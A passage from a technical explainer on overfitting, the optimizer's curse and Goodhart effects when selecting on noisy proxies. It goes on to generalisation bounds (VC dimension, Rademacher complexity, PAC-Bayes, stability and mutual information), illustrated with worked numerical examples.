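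In the bus example, the noise has a variance of 5. If the operator fits the best slope to one trip past one set of roadworks and one trip past three, the covariances are 0.5 and 4.5. The second trip has nine times as much influence on its own prediction as the first, because its larger input affects the slope more. The covariances sum to 5, and with *n* = 2 the expected gap is also 5. The sample in the original example had a gap of 5.6, slightly above this average.

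### Twenty parameters and a hundred examples

Least squares picks the parameters that minimise the squared error on the training data. For a linear model with *p* parameters and noise variance σ², the covariances add up to σ²*p*, so the expected gap is 2σ²*p*/*n*. With 100 examples, 20 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the expected gap is 0.4.

If the true relationship is in the model class, the expected training error is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8, and the expected error on fresh labels at the same inputs is 1 + 20/100 = 1.2. The best possible predictor would have an expected error of 1.0 on both. The model fits a fifth of the noise in the training labels, which lowers its training error by 0.2. The fresh labels have different noise, so fitting the training noise raises the error on them by 0.2.

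For other methods, statisticians divide the sum of the covariances by σ² and call the result the degrees of freedom. This can be much larger than the number of parameters in the final model. Suppose the labels are pure, normally distributed noise, and a statistician has 20 uncorrelated inputs but keeps only the one that fits best. The final model has one parameter but about 4.9 degrees of freedom, because the search for that input also used the noise. Its expected gap is about 0.10, compared with 0.02 if the statistician had picked the input in advance. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares a search of every subset with the lasso, which shrinks its parameters as it selects them. When both methods keep the same average number of inputs, the subset search generally has a much more optimistic training error.

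The formula assumes that new cases have the same inputs as the old ones. *On Measuring Model Complexity in Heteroscedastic Linear Regression* (2022) warns that the formula may be a poor guide when new cases can have very different inputs. If the inputs come at random from a normal distribution, the 20-parameter model's expected error on new cases is about 1.25, close to the earlier 1.2. With 90 parameters, the expected error is 11 for new cases with new inputs and 1.9 for new cases with the old inputs.

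The restriction matters most for a model that fits its training data exactly. Then *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> = *y*<sub>i</sub>, so each covariance is σ² and the expected error on fresh labels at the old inputs is 2σ², whatever method produced the fit. The formula therefore gives the same value for a network that interpolates its data sensibly as for one whose predictions vary wildly between the training points.

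### Adding the gap back

If we know the expected gap, we can add it to the training error. Mallows' *C*<sub>p</sub>, a criterion that Colin Mallows published in 1973, does this for least squares in one common form:

$$C_p=\text{training error}+\frac{2\sigma^2p}{n}.$$

In the example above, this gives 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 on average, which is the correct error at the same inputs. The statistician has to know or estimate the noise variance.

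Akaike's information criterion extends the idea to models that output probabilities. It is usually written as −2 log(likelihood) + 2*p*, where the likelihood is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed data. Dividing by 2*n* gives the average cross-entropy on the training data plus *p*/*n*, so a classifier with 20 parameters and 100 training examples would get a penalty of 0.2. When the noise is normal and its variance is known, Akaike's criterion and *C*<sub>p</sub> rank linear models in the same order.

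Efron applied his correction to a professional football player's field-goal attempts. A two-parameter model used the distance of each kick to predict whether it would succeed, and it got 31 of 100 kicks wrong. Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.310 was too low by only 0.012. When he fitted the model to 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and he estimated that this error rate was too low by 0.066.

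Iyengar and colleagues give a more general approximation. For a smooth loss and a fit without constraints, the expected gap is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}J),$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss at the best parameters, *J* measures the size of the gradients from single examples there, and Tr sums the diagonal entries. If the model is correct and the loss is cross-entropy, *H* equals *J*. The trace is then the number of parameters, which gives Akaike's penalty. In the bus example, *H* is 10 and *J* is 100, so the formula gives 100/(10 × 2) = 5 again. But it requires *H* to have an inverse, so it does not apply to a large network with a continuous range of equally good parameter settings.

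A corrected score becomes too optimistic again if someone uses it to choose a model. *Excess Optimism* (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016) studies this second bias. It cites Leo Breiman's rough calculation for a search over all subsets of uncorrelated, useless inputs. For 20 inputs, 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, his result means that the lowest *C*<sub>p</sub> is too low by about 0.17. The chosen subset's *C*<sub>p</sub> averages about 0.95, which is better than any real predictor could achieve, while its error on fresh labels is about 1.11.

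Tibshirani and Rosset also show that this bias limits the harm from selection. The chosen model's expected error is at most that of the best single choice made in advance, plus the bias in the winning score. The actual harm may be far below this limit. In the example of the 1,000 guessers, the winning score is 16 points too high, but choosing the winner does no harm.

### Using a fresh score

Developers of large models usually can't calculate the covariances, so they measure the loss on a validation set, made up of examples that they did not use for fitting. They use this loss to compare models, settings or stopping points. The noise in the validation labels did not influence the fitted parameters, so each model's validation loss is unbiased.

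Choosing the model with the best validation score brings back the optimizer's curse, usually in a milder form. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and a developer compares them on 10,000 validation examples. Each score has a standard error of 0.3 points, so if the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by about 0.46 points on average. Real models tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the bias smaller. To estimate the winner's accuracy without this bias, the developer needs a third set of examples, the test set, and should use it only once. Many research groups choose models using the same public test set, which causes the same problem on a larger scale.

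Holding out data leaves less for training. Cross-validation reduces this problem by using each example for training in some fits and for testing in another. The *K*-fold version splits the data into *K* parts, leaves out a different one in each of *K* fits, and averages the losses on the parts left out. Iyengar and colleagues point out that with a small *K*, the estimated loss is too high because each fit uses less data than the final model will. Leaving out one example at a time almost removes this bias but requires *n* fits for *n* examples, which would take far too much computation for a large network.

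Cross-validation can also be very noisy. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) fits a curve to 20 simulated points. The training error is 1.99 and the true error at the same inputs is 2.40, but leave-one-out cross-validation gives 3.59. A single point accounts for 40% of that estimate. In a simulation with 100 datasets, the cross-validated error averaged 1.16 against a true error of 1.07. Cross-validation estimated the method's average error reasonably well, but it was poor at identifying which of the 100 fitted models were worse than usual.

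The best way to get a fresh score may depend on how much the options differ. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares ways to estimate the value of the treatment that did best in a dataset. In cross-fitting, analysts choose a treatment on one part of the data, score it on another and then swap the parts. This worked best when the treatments were similar. When they differed moderately, methods that repeatedly resample the data often had low error.

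In early stopping, the developer ends a training run once validation loss has not improved for a while, then goes back to the saved model with the lowest validation loss. Picking the lowest loss also makes that model look better than it is, but models saved close together in a run make similar predictions, so the bias tends to be smaller than when picking from the same number of unrelated models.

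### A growing gap does not imply a rising test loss

Each extra parameter in the least-squares example adds 0.02 to the expected gap, whether or not it improves the model. A useless parameter also adds 0.01 to the expected error on fresh labels. But if the parameter lets the model capture a real pattern that accounts for 0.05 of the squared error, the expected error on fresh labels falls by 0.04.

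The same is true of training time. The table below shows the results of running the bus operator's gradient descent from a slope of 0 again, but averaged over all possible disturbances to one trip past one set of roadworks and one trip past three. In the last column, each set of roadworks delays the bus by four minutes instead of two.

| Step | Expected gap | Expected test loss, true slope 2 | Expected test loss, true slope 4 |
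|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25.00 | 85.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 10.63 | 25.63 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 7.66 | 11.41 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 7.23 | 8.16 |
| 4 | 4.69 | 7.28 | 7.51 |
| 5 | 4.84 | 7.37 | 7.42 |
| limit | 5.00 | 7.50 | 7.50 |

The gap between training and test loss depends on the noise and on how closely the model fits its labels, so it is the same for both true slopes. Between steps 3 and 4, the gap grows by 0.31, while expected test loss rises by 0.05 if the true slope is 2 but falls by 0.65 if it is 4. With the steeper slope, the model still has more to learn from the data, and this outweighs the extra noise it fits. The optimizer's curse and the optimism formula explain why the gap grows, but test loss rises only if further fitting adds more error than it removes.

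## When pushing a noisy proxy makes the target worse

The optimizer's curse inflates the winner's score without making the winner itself worse. Stricter selection does harm only if it starts to favour lucky candidates over good ones, which depends on the kind of noise in the proxy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this with a simple model. Each candidate has a target value *G* and a proxy value *M* = *G* + ξ, where ξ is a discrepancy. The question is what happens to the average target among the top fraction α of candidates, ranked by *M*, as α shrinks. In most of the paper the discrepancy is independent of the target, so a good candidate is no more or less likely to be lucky than a bad one. The correlation ρ between *M* and *G* across all candidates then depends only on the ratio of the two variances:

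$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},\qquad \varepsilon^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

A correlation of 0.99 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.14, so the discrepancy varies about a seventh as much as the target.

### Three kinds of noise with the same correlation

Suppose the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a candidate is kept only if its proxy value is at least *m*. The best candidate, with a target of 1, needs a discrepancy of at least *m* − 1, while the worst, with a target of 0, needs at least *m*. How strongly a high threshold favours better candidates depends on how much more likely a discrepancy of at least *m* − 1 is than one of at least *m*.

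With exponential noise, the chance of a discrepancy above *x* is *e*<sup>−λ*x*</sup>. For any threshold *m* above 1, the best candidate is *e*<sup>λ</sup> times as likely to pass as the worst. Raising the threshold therefore removes the same fraction of good and bad candidates, and the average target value of those that pass stops changing.

With power-law noise, the chance of a discrepancy above *x* falls much more slowly, in proportion to *x*<sup>−(β−1)</sup>. The best candidate's advantage is then (*m*/(*m* − 1))<sup>β−1</sup>. For β = 5, it is 16 times as likely to pass at *m* = 2, but only 1.5 times as likely at *m* = 10. When selection is very strict, which candidates pass depends almost entirely on luck, and the average target returns to its value before selection.

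With normal noise, the best candidate's advantage grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang pair this noise with a normally distributed target, which has no maximum, and the average target keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The table shows the average target among the candidates kept, with an overall correlation of 0.99 in each case. The last column is in standard deviations above the mean.

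| Fraction kept | Even target, exponential noise | Even target, power-law noise (β = 5) | Normal target, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 14% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.57 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2.13 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2.64 |
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 3.33 |
| 0.01% | 0.96 | 0.79 | 3.92 |
| One in a million | 0.96 | 0.62 | 4.90 |

In the normal case, the proxy becomes less informative as selection tightens. The correlation between *M* and *G* is 0.95 within the top 14%, 0.91 within the top 1% and 0.80 within the top millionth. The remaining candidates have nearly the same proxy value, so noise accounts for more of the differences between them. But this is benign, since the target keeps improving.

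With power-law noise, the correlation among the candidates that pass turns negative. Power-law noise that is at least *x* exceeds *x* by *x*/(β − 2) on average, so a candidate that needed more noise to pass tends to exceed the threshold by more. At a threshold of 2 with β = 5, passing candidates with a target of 1 have an average proxy value of 2.33, while those with a target of 0 average 2.67. In the table's example, the correlation within the top 3% is about −0.3, but the average target there is still 0.96, almost the best that selection can achieve. A negative correlation among the candidates that pass is therefore a reason to stop selecting, but it does not mean that the selection so far has lowered the average target.

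### A rule of thumb for how far to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn their results into a rule of thumb, that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than

$$\alpha\approx\varepsilon=\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}.$$

For a correlation of 0.99, this gives the top 14%. For 0.9, it gives the top 48% (the paper prints 49%). Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few real proxies come close to that, so most strict selection would be unsafe by this rule.

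The rule is too strict even for the cases it was derived from, because the paper at one point takes the variance of a uniformly distributed target to be 1 instead of 1/12. With the correct variance, the average target levels off or peaks at about α = ε/√12 for both exponential and power-law noise, which is the top 4% for a correlation of 0.99 and the top 14% for 0.9.

For normal noise, the paper gives a far looser limit of about exp(−1/(2ε²)), or one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. The correlation becomes weak at that limit, but the target keeps rising beyond it. In another of the paper's examples, both the target and the discrepancy follow power laws, and the discrepancy has the thicker tail. With ε = 1/256, the harm begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million. Deciding how far to select therefore requires knowing not only the overall correlation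 but also something about extreme discrepancies, which are rare and so hard to measure.

### The argument for maximising the proxy anyway

When the noise in a proxy is unrelated to the target and roughly constant in size, it is usually still best to maximise the proxy. The highest-scoring option's score will be too high, but no other option has a better expected target value.

In 1965, Efron proved a theorem that makes this precise for a large family of distributions. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, as is true of the normal, exponential and uniform distributions. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) explains that if two independent quantities have log-concave densities, the expected value of each never falls as their sum rises. The proxy is the sum of the target and the discrepancy, so if these are independent and have log-concave densities, a higher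 proxy value never implies a lower expected target. The exponential case in the table is on the boundary of this family, which is why the target levels off there without falling. The conditions are not necessary, and *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) gives examples of dependent pairs without log-concave densities that behave the same way.

Power-law noise is not log-concave. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result about such noise. Suppose the discrepancy is independent of the target and subexponential, which roughly means that when two draws have a very large sum, one draw almost always accounts for most of it. If the target has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail, the average target among the selected candidates returns to the average among all candidates as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic,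 although it leaves the target no worse than random choice would. If large discrepancies instead become rare faster than any exponential, and the target has no upper limit, the average target among the selected candidates rises without limit.

The first result also partly answers a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. For an evenly spread target and log-normal noise, they calculated numerically that the average target rises, falls and then rises again, but warned that the calculations may be unreliable. Log-normal noise is subexponential, so the average must eventually fall back to 0.5, even if the second rise is real.

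The argument for maximising also depends on the noise being about the same size everywhere. A learned model's errors are often larger for inputs unlike its training data, so searching for the input with the highest predicted value may lead to those inputs.

### When the discrepancy depends on the target

Results that look safe can fail when the target and the discrepancy are not independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target has a standard normal distribution and the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, the expected target rises without limit as selection gets stricter. Suppose instead that candidates with a target above 1 or below −1 have no discrepancy. The proxy is now more accurate, but stricter selection works less well. To reach a threshold of 10, an excellent candidate needs a target ten standard deviations above the mean, while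 a mediocre one with a target of 1 needs a discrepancy of 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations. Nearly every candidate who passes is therefore mediocre. The paper gives the limit of the expected target as 0, but the limit is 1 because selection still favours the better of the mediocre candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence in two cases. In the first, the target and the discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. As the threshold *m* rises, the average target among the selected candidates approaches

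$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the proxy and the target before any selection. If the variables are jointly normal, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the target therefore never becomes harmful. The paper assumes that the target varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees a positive correlation. Without that assumption, the correlation can be negative from the start. For example, *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5 give a coefficient of −0.25, so the target falls without limit as the proxy increases.

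In the second case, the target is never negative and has an average of 1, and candidates with low targets tend to have large discrepancies. Extreme selection drives the average target to 0, its lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the target falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. This holds at a given threshold, but the same threshold also keeps fewer candidates when the tail is lighter. If selection keeps a given, very small fraction α of candidates, their average target is about α however heavy the tail is.

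El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the target, but its tail is slightly thicker for worse candidates. The average target then falls without limit as the proxy is pushed higher. Checking that a proxy's errors have the same average and spread for good and bad candidates would not reveal this problem.

They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's taste. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between estimated and true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest estimated satisfaction had a true score of 986, while the best version scored 56,539. The scoring formula contributes to this result because a few near-perfect matches can dominate a total. A recommendation that exactly matches the user's taste earns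 100,000 points, and one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100.

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort such results into four outcomes: no Goodhart effect, benign, weak and strong. There is no effect if the proxy stays informative and the target reaches its maximum. Their formal definitions overlap, since in the normal case the correlation stays positive as it approaches zero, which satisfies the definitions of both "no effect" and "benign".

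Authors also define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when the correlation among the top candidates becomes negative. The case in the table's power-law column is therefore strong by that definition but only weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's stricter one. Kwa and colleagues would call it catastrophic.

### Gradient steps against random draws

All these models treat optimisation as drawing candidates at random and keeping the best. Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether gradient descent behaves differently. He proposed comparing candidates with equal proxy values, some found by random sampling and others by local search.

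Two people at a workshop ran a version of this experiment. They made a "true" function by training a small neural network on random data, then trained a second network of the same design, the proxy, on only 50 points from the first. They drew a million random inputs, optimised each with 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and sorted the original and optimised inputs into narrow bands by proxy value. Within a band, the optimised inputs fairly consistently had lower true values than the originals. As a check, they picked the best of 100 random inputs instead of taking gradient steps. This made no difference to true values within a band, as expected.

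Training the proxy to match the slopes of the true function at the sampled points, instead of its values, reversed the result. Inputs found by gradient steps then did better than random ones with the same proxy value. A likely explanation is that gradient steps follow the proxy's slope, and fitting values at 50 points leaves the slope between them poorly determined.

This experiment compares two ways of reaching the same proxy value and shows that the expected target depends on how that value was reached, as well as on the value itself. It does not show that gradient steps made the inputs worse than they had been, and gradient steps may reach high proxy values that random sampling almost never finds. The experiment also concerns a search over inputs to a fitted model, not the fitting itself.

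### Whether these models describe training

When the proxy is negative training loss and the target is negative test loss, the discrepancy *M* − *G* is the generalisation gap.

The tail theorems let the threshold for *M* rise without limit, but *M* cannot rise above zero because squared error and cross-entropy cannot fall below zero. Maier and colleagues nevertheless apply the theorems to training, including to the difference between the loss on a sample and the loss on the whole source. They write the proxy as *e*<sup>−loss</sup>, which lies between 0 and 1. If the target is the same function of test loss, it also lies between 0 and 1, so the discrepancy lies between −1 and 1. Neither the target nor the discrepancy can then have a heavy tail, and the target cannot fall without limit.

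Ranking models by *e*<sup>−loss</sup> or by negative loss gives the same order, so the top fraction contains the same models with the same test losses. But the discrepancy can have a heavy tail on one scale and not on the other, so the thickness of the tail cannot be what decides whether training harms the model.

A limit on the proxy does not make training safe, however. When training loss is zero, the gap between training and test loss equals the test loss, which has no upper limit under squared error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that if the proxy has no long tail but the target does, large discrepancies are essentially the same thing as very bad values of the target. They add that their theorems do not cover this case, because the target and the discrepancy are probably not independent.

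In the bus example, the gap and the test loss are not independent, because the slope determines both. For a slope *w*, the gap is 4*w* − 4 and the test loss is 5 + 5(*w* − 2)². Suppose we draw slopes from a power law, which gives the gap a heavy tail. Slopes with enormous gaps also have enormous training losses, so selecting for low training loss discards them first. As long as some slopes are near 2.4, the selected slopes approach 2.4 and their test loss approaches 5.80, as they did when we drew slopes evenly between 0 and 4.

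The rule of thumb fails here too. Across those evenly drawn slopes, the correlation between training and test loss was 0.79, so by the rule, one should keep at least the top 78%. But keeping only the top 10% roughly halved the average test loss.

The argument for maximising also requires the noise to be the same size for every model, and here it isn't. Across all possible disturbances to a sample of two trips, one past one set of roadworks and one past three, the training loss of the true slope has a standard deviation of 2.8. For a slope of 0, it is 14.4. The worse model has the noisier score, which raises the risk that it gets the lowest loss by chance. But its loss is also much higher on average, and a slope of 0 beats the true slope in only one of the 16 possible samples.

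In a large network, many different parameter settings can classify every training example correctly, so they tie on training error. Once selection has reached these settings, shrinking α further towards zero only picks among the ties. Training on cross-entropy may still continue, because cross-entropy can still fall as the network becomes more confident.

A procedure called Guess and Check carries out this kind of selection literally. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), it draws random networks and keeps only those with zero training error. A random function has a 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> chance of fitting *n* yes-or-no labels, or about one in a million for 20 labels. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes a version for models that multiply several matrices together, in which the researcher keeps drawing models until the training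 loss falls below a chosen threshold.

If the candidates were random functions, those that fitted all 20 labels would still get only half of new cases right, so selecting one in a million would neither improve nor worsen test accuracy. Networks can do better than half if the draw favours functions that extend the pattern in the training data to new inputs, and worse if it favours functions that break it.

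## Guarantees on the gap between training and test loss

Someone replying to Garrabrant's question about gradient descent treated test loss as the target and training loss as the proxy. They pointed out that statistical learning theory already studies how many examples developers need before a low training loss implies a low test loss, and whether a given sample represents its source well enough. The theory's main results are upper bounds on the generalisation gap. The oldest of these bounds hold for every model in a class at once, so they stay valid however hard a developer searches the class for a low training loss.

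### From one model to every model

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, as the share of wrong answers does. For a model that somebody fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality, which Xu and Raginsky (2017) use in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, limits the chance that the two losses differ by more than *t*:

$$P\big(|L(f)-\hat L_n(f)|>t\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

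With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side falls to 5% at *t* = 0.0136. So with 95% confidence, the model's training loss is within 1.4 percentage points of its test loss.

Now let the developer choose among *N* models after seeing the data. The chance that at least one of them has a gap above *t* is at most *N* times the chance for a single model. Setting this total to δ gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

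For a million models, *t* is 3.0 points. The bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so a million times as many models roughly doubles it. The bound is also close to the gap that can actually occur, since the best of a million independent guessers on 10,000 items scores on average 2.4 points above its true accuracy.

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> possible settings. For this network, the same formula gives a bound of about 33 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it holds for any model. The developer would need 11 million examples to reduce the bound to 1, and 4.4 billion to reduce it to 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

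Uniform convergence means that, as the sample grows, training loss approaches test loss for all models in the class at the same time, so the quantity *S* in the earlier bound on excess loss shrinks to zero. If *S* is 3 points, the model with the lowest training loss has a test loss at most 2*S*, or 6 points, above that of the best model in the class.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting parameter settings overstates how much choice the developer has, because many settings give the same answers on the sample. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a way to count the distinct sets of answers instead. A class of yes-or-no classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, some classifier in the class produces it. The VC dimension *V* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Classifiers that divide a plane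 with a straight line can shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

A class with VC dimension *V* can produce at most (*n* + 1)<sup>*V*</sup> different labellings of *n* points. For a linear classifier with nine inputs and a constant, *V* is 10, and the limit for 10,000 points is about 10<sup>40</sup>, out of roughly 10<sup>3,010</sup> conceivable labellings. Xu and Raginsky analyse a method that uses one half of the data to pick a representative classifier for each labelling, and the other half to find the representative with the fewest errors. Its expected gap on the second half is at most

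$$\sqrt{\frac{V\ln(n_1+1)}{2n_2}},$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the halves. With 5,000 examples in each and *V* = 10, this is 9 points. It passes 100 points when *V* reaches about 1,200.

Neural networks far exceed that limit, since their VC dimension is usually at least their number of parameters. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) lists upper bounds of 26 to 187 million on the VC dimension of networks trained on only 55,000 images.

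Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise on the particular sample at hand. Give each example a random sign σ<sub>i</sub>, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and look for the model whose losses match the signs best:

$$\hat R_n=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\max_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\Big].$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class then satisfies

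$$L(f)\;\le\;\hat L_n(f)+2\hat R_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the class contains a single model, its complexity is zero, because the random signs cancel on average. If the class can produce any labelling of the sample, some model makes errors exactly where the sign is +1. The complexity is then 1/2, so the second term alone is 1 and the bound is vacuous. This is the case for large networks, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found when they trained networks to fit random labels. Some versions of the bound use the size of the trained weights to narrow the class, but Dziugaite and Roy found that these were also vacuous for networks trained in the ordinary way.

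The reply to Garrabrant used the VC dimension to work out how many examples developers need, and Rademacher complexity to work out how representative the sample is. It also conceded that this theory is inadequate for deep learning. Networks learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests they need. A model class may also contain terrible models that fit the sample perfectly, and these inflate the bound even if training never finds them.

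### PAC-Bayes and the first useful numbers for networks

The argument for *N* models gives each model an equal share of the 5% risk that the bound fails. Theorists can divide the risk unequally. Before seeing the data, they assign each model *h* a prior weight *P*(*h*), with weights that add up to 1, and give the model a share in proportion. A one-sided version of the bound is then

$$L(h)\;\le\;\hat L_n(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

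The bound is tighter for models that seemed more likely in advance. A common prior favours models with short descriptions, which makes ln(1/*P*(*h*)) about 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed model. With 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 19 percentage points for a model that fits into 1,000 bits. The bound becomes vacuous at about 3.6 kilobytes, whereas the network with a million parameters takes up 4 megabytes uncompressed.

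PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this idea to continuous parameters. The developer no longer uses a single model but a distribution *Q* over models, and draws a new model from it for each prediction. In a slightly weakened form, the bound is

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L_n(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The KL divergence is the average of ln(*Q*/*P*) over models drawn from *Q*. It is zero if the developer ignores the data and keeps the prior, and it grows as *Q* concentrates on models that were unlikely under the prior. A broad *Q* has a lower KL divergence than a narrow one, so if training ends in a region where many nearby parameter settings work about equally well, the developer can spread *Q* over the whole region and get a tighter bound.

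Dziugaite and Roy used this to compute what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. Their networks learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. After ordinary training, Dziugaite and Roy replaced each weight with a normal distribution, then adjusted the centres and widths of these distributions to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights because those do not depend on the data.

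For a network with 471,000 parameters, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or roughly 1/64 of a bit per parameter. The randomised network misclassified 2.8% of the training images. With these figures, the formula above bounds its test error at about 24%, and the sharper version in the paper gives 16.1%. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the randomised networks' measured test errors ranged from 3.2% to 3.5%.

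A network of the same design trained on random labels had a KL divergence of 201,131 nats and a vacuous bound of 135%, which is appropriate because its test error was about 50%. The two networks have the same VC dimension, so a bound based only on the hypothesis class cannot distinguish the one that learned to recognise digits from the one that memorised random labels, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound can. Strictly, the 16.1% bound applies to the randomised network, not the ordinarily trained one, which misclassified only 1.8% of test images.

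### Stability

Other bounds are based on how much the trained model depends on any single example, rather than on the size of the class. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced the standard definition in 2002. In one common form, a training method has uniform stability β if replacing one training example never changes the trained model's loss on any case by more than β.

The expected gap is then at most β. To see why, let *f* be the model trained on the sample and *f*<sup>(i)</sup> the model trained after swapping example *i* for a fresh one. Since example *i* is new to *f*<sup>(i)</sup>, the average loss of *f*<sup>(i)</sup> on it equals the expected test loss. Hence

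$$\text{expected gap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f^{(i)}(x_i),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\big]\;\le\;\beta.$$

In the bus example, the expected gap after one step of gradient descent is 2.50. If the operator had recorded a different trip with the same number of roadworks in place of a sampled trip, the loss on the sampled trip would rise by exactly this amount on average.

Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer applied this in 2016 to stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example, or a few, at each step. Suppose the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), and changes by at most *G* when the parameters move by one unit. For sufficiently small step sizes α<sub>t</sub>, they proved that

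$$\beta\;\le\;\frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

With *G* = 1, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, each pass through the data adds 0.02 to the bound, which reaches 0.2 after ten passes and is vacuous after fifty. Few other guarantees depend so directly on the length of training, and this one gives a reason to stop early. However, the loss of a neural network is not convex, and the guarantee then requires step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/*t*.

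Uniform stability also has to hold for the worst possible data. If a method trains long enough to fit random yes-or-no labels perfectly, its gap on such data is 50 percentage points, so its β is at least 0.5. The same β applies to real labels, so the bound for them is also at least 50 points, even if the method works very well on them.

### Information as a measure of optimisation pressure

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied an analyst who computes many results from a dataset and reports one of them. If the noise in each result has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

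$$\big|\text{average overestimate}\big|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2I}.$$

Here *I* is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the full set of results, which is how much knowing the results reduces uncertainty about the choice, measured in nats. If the analyst decides in advance which result to report, *I* is zero and there is no bias. If the analyst picks the highest of *m* equally good, independent candidates, *I* is ln *m*.

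For the 1,000 guessers on 100 items, *I* is 6.9 nats and σ is 5 points, so the winner's score is at most 18.6 points too high on average. The actual figure was 16.1. Russo and Zou note that for normal noise, the ratio of the bound to the actual gap approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows.

Of all the quantities in learning theory, this is the closest to a measure of optimisation pressure. If the analyst picks at random from the top fraction α of such candidates, the choice uses ln(1/α) nats. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same fraction α to describe pressure. Selecting from the top millionth takes 13.8 nats, or 20 bits. A similar shorthand in Garrabrant's question counts drawing 2<sup>*k*</sup> candidates and keeping the best as *k* bits of optimisation.

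Unlike α, mutual information measures only how much the selection depends on noise. Suppose one of the 1,000 classifiers has a true accuracy of 90% and the rest guess. That classifier will score highest on almost any sample of 100 items, so the choice barely depends on the sample. The mutual information and the bias are therefore both close to zero, even though the developer searched just as many candidates. Russo and Zou contrast this with stability, which does not depend on how clear the pattern in the data is.

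Xu and Raginsky extended the result from a choice among listed candidates to training in general:

$$\big|\text{expected gap}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(\text{data};\text{model})}.$$

A method usually cannot minimise both training loss and the gap between training and test loss. A developer can trade one against the other by adding noise to training, or by adding a penalty to the training loss proportional to the mutual information between the data and the model. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) connects this to PAC-Bayes. With the best possible prior, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, averaged over all possible samples, equals this mutual information.

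Mutual information still does not track the progress of an ordinary training run. In the bus operator's gradient descent, the slope starts at zero whatever the data, so it contains no information about them. After one step, the slope is half the best slope for the sample, and anybody who knows the starting point and step size can work out the best slope from it. Over the 16 possible pairs of disturbances, the information therefore jumps to 2.5 nats at the first step and stays there, while the expected gap rises gradually from 2.50 to 5.00.

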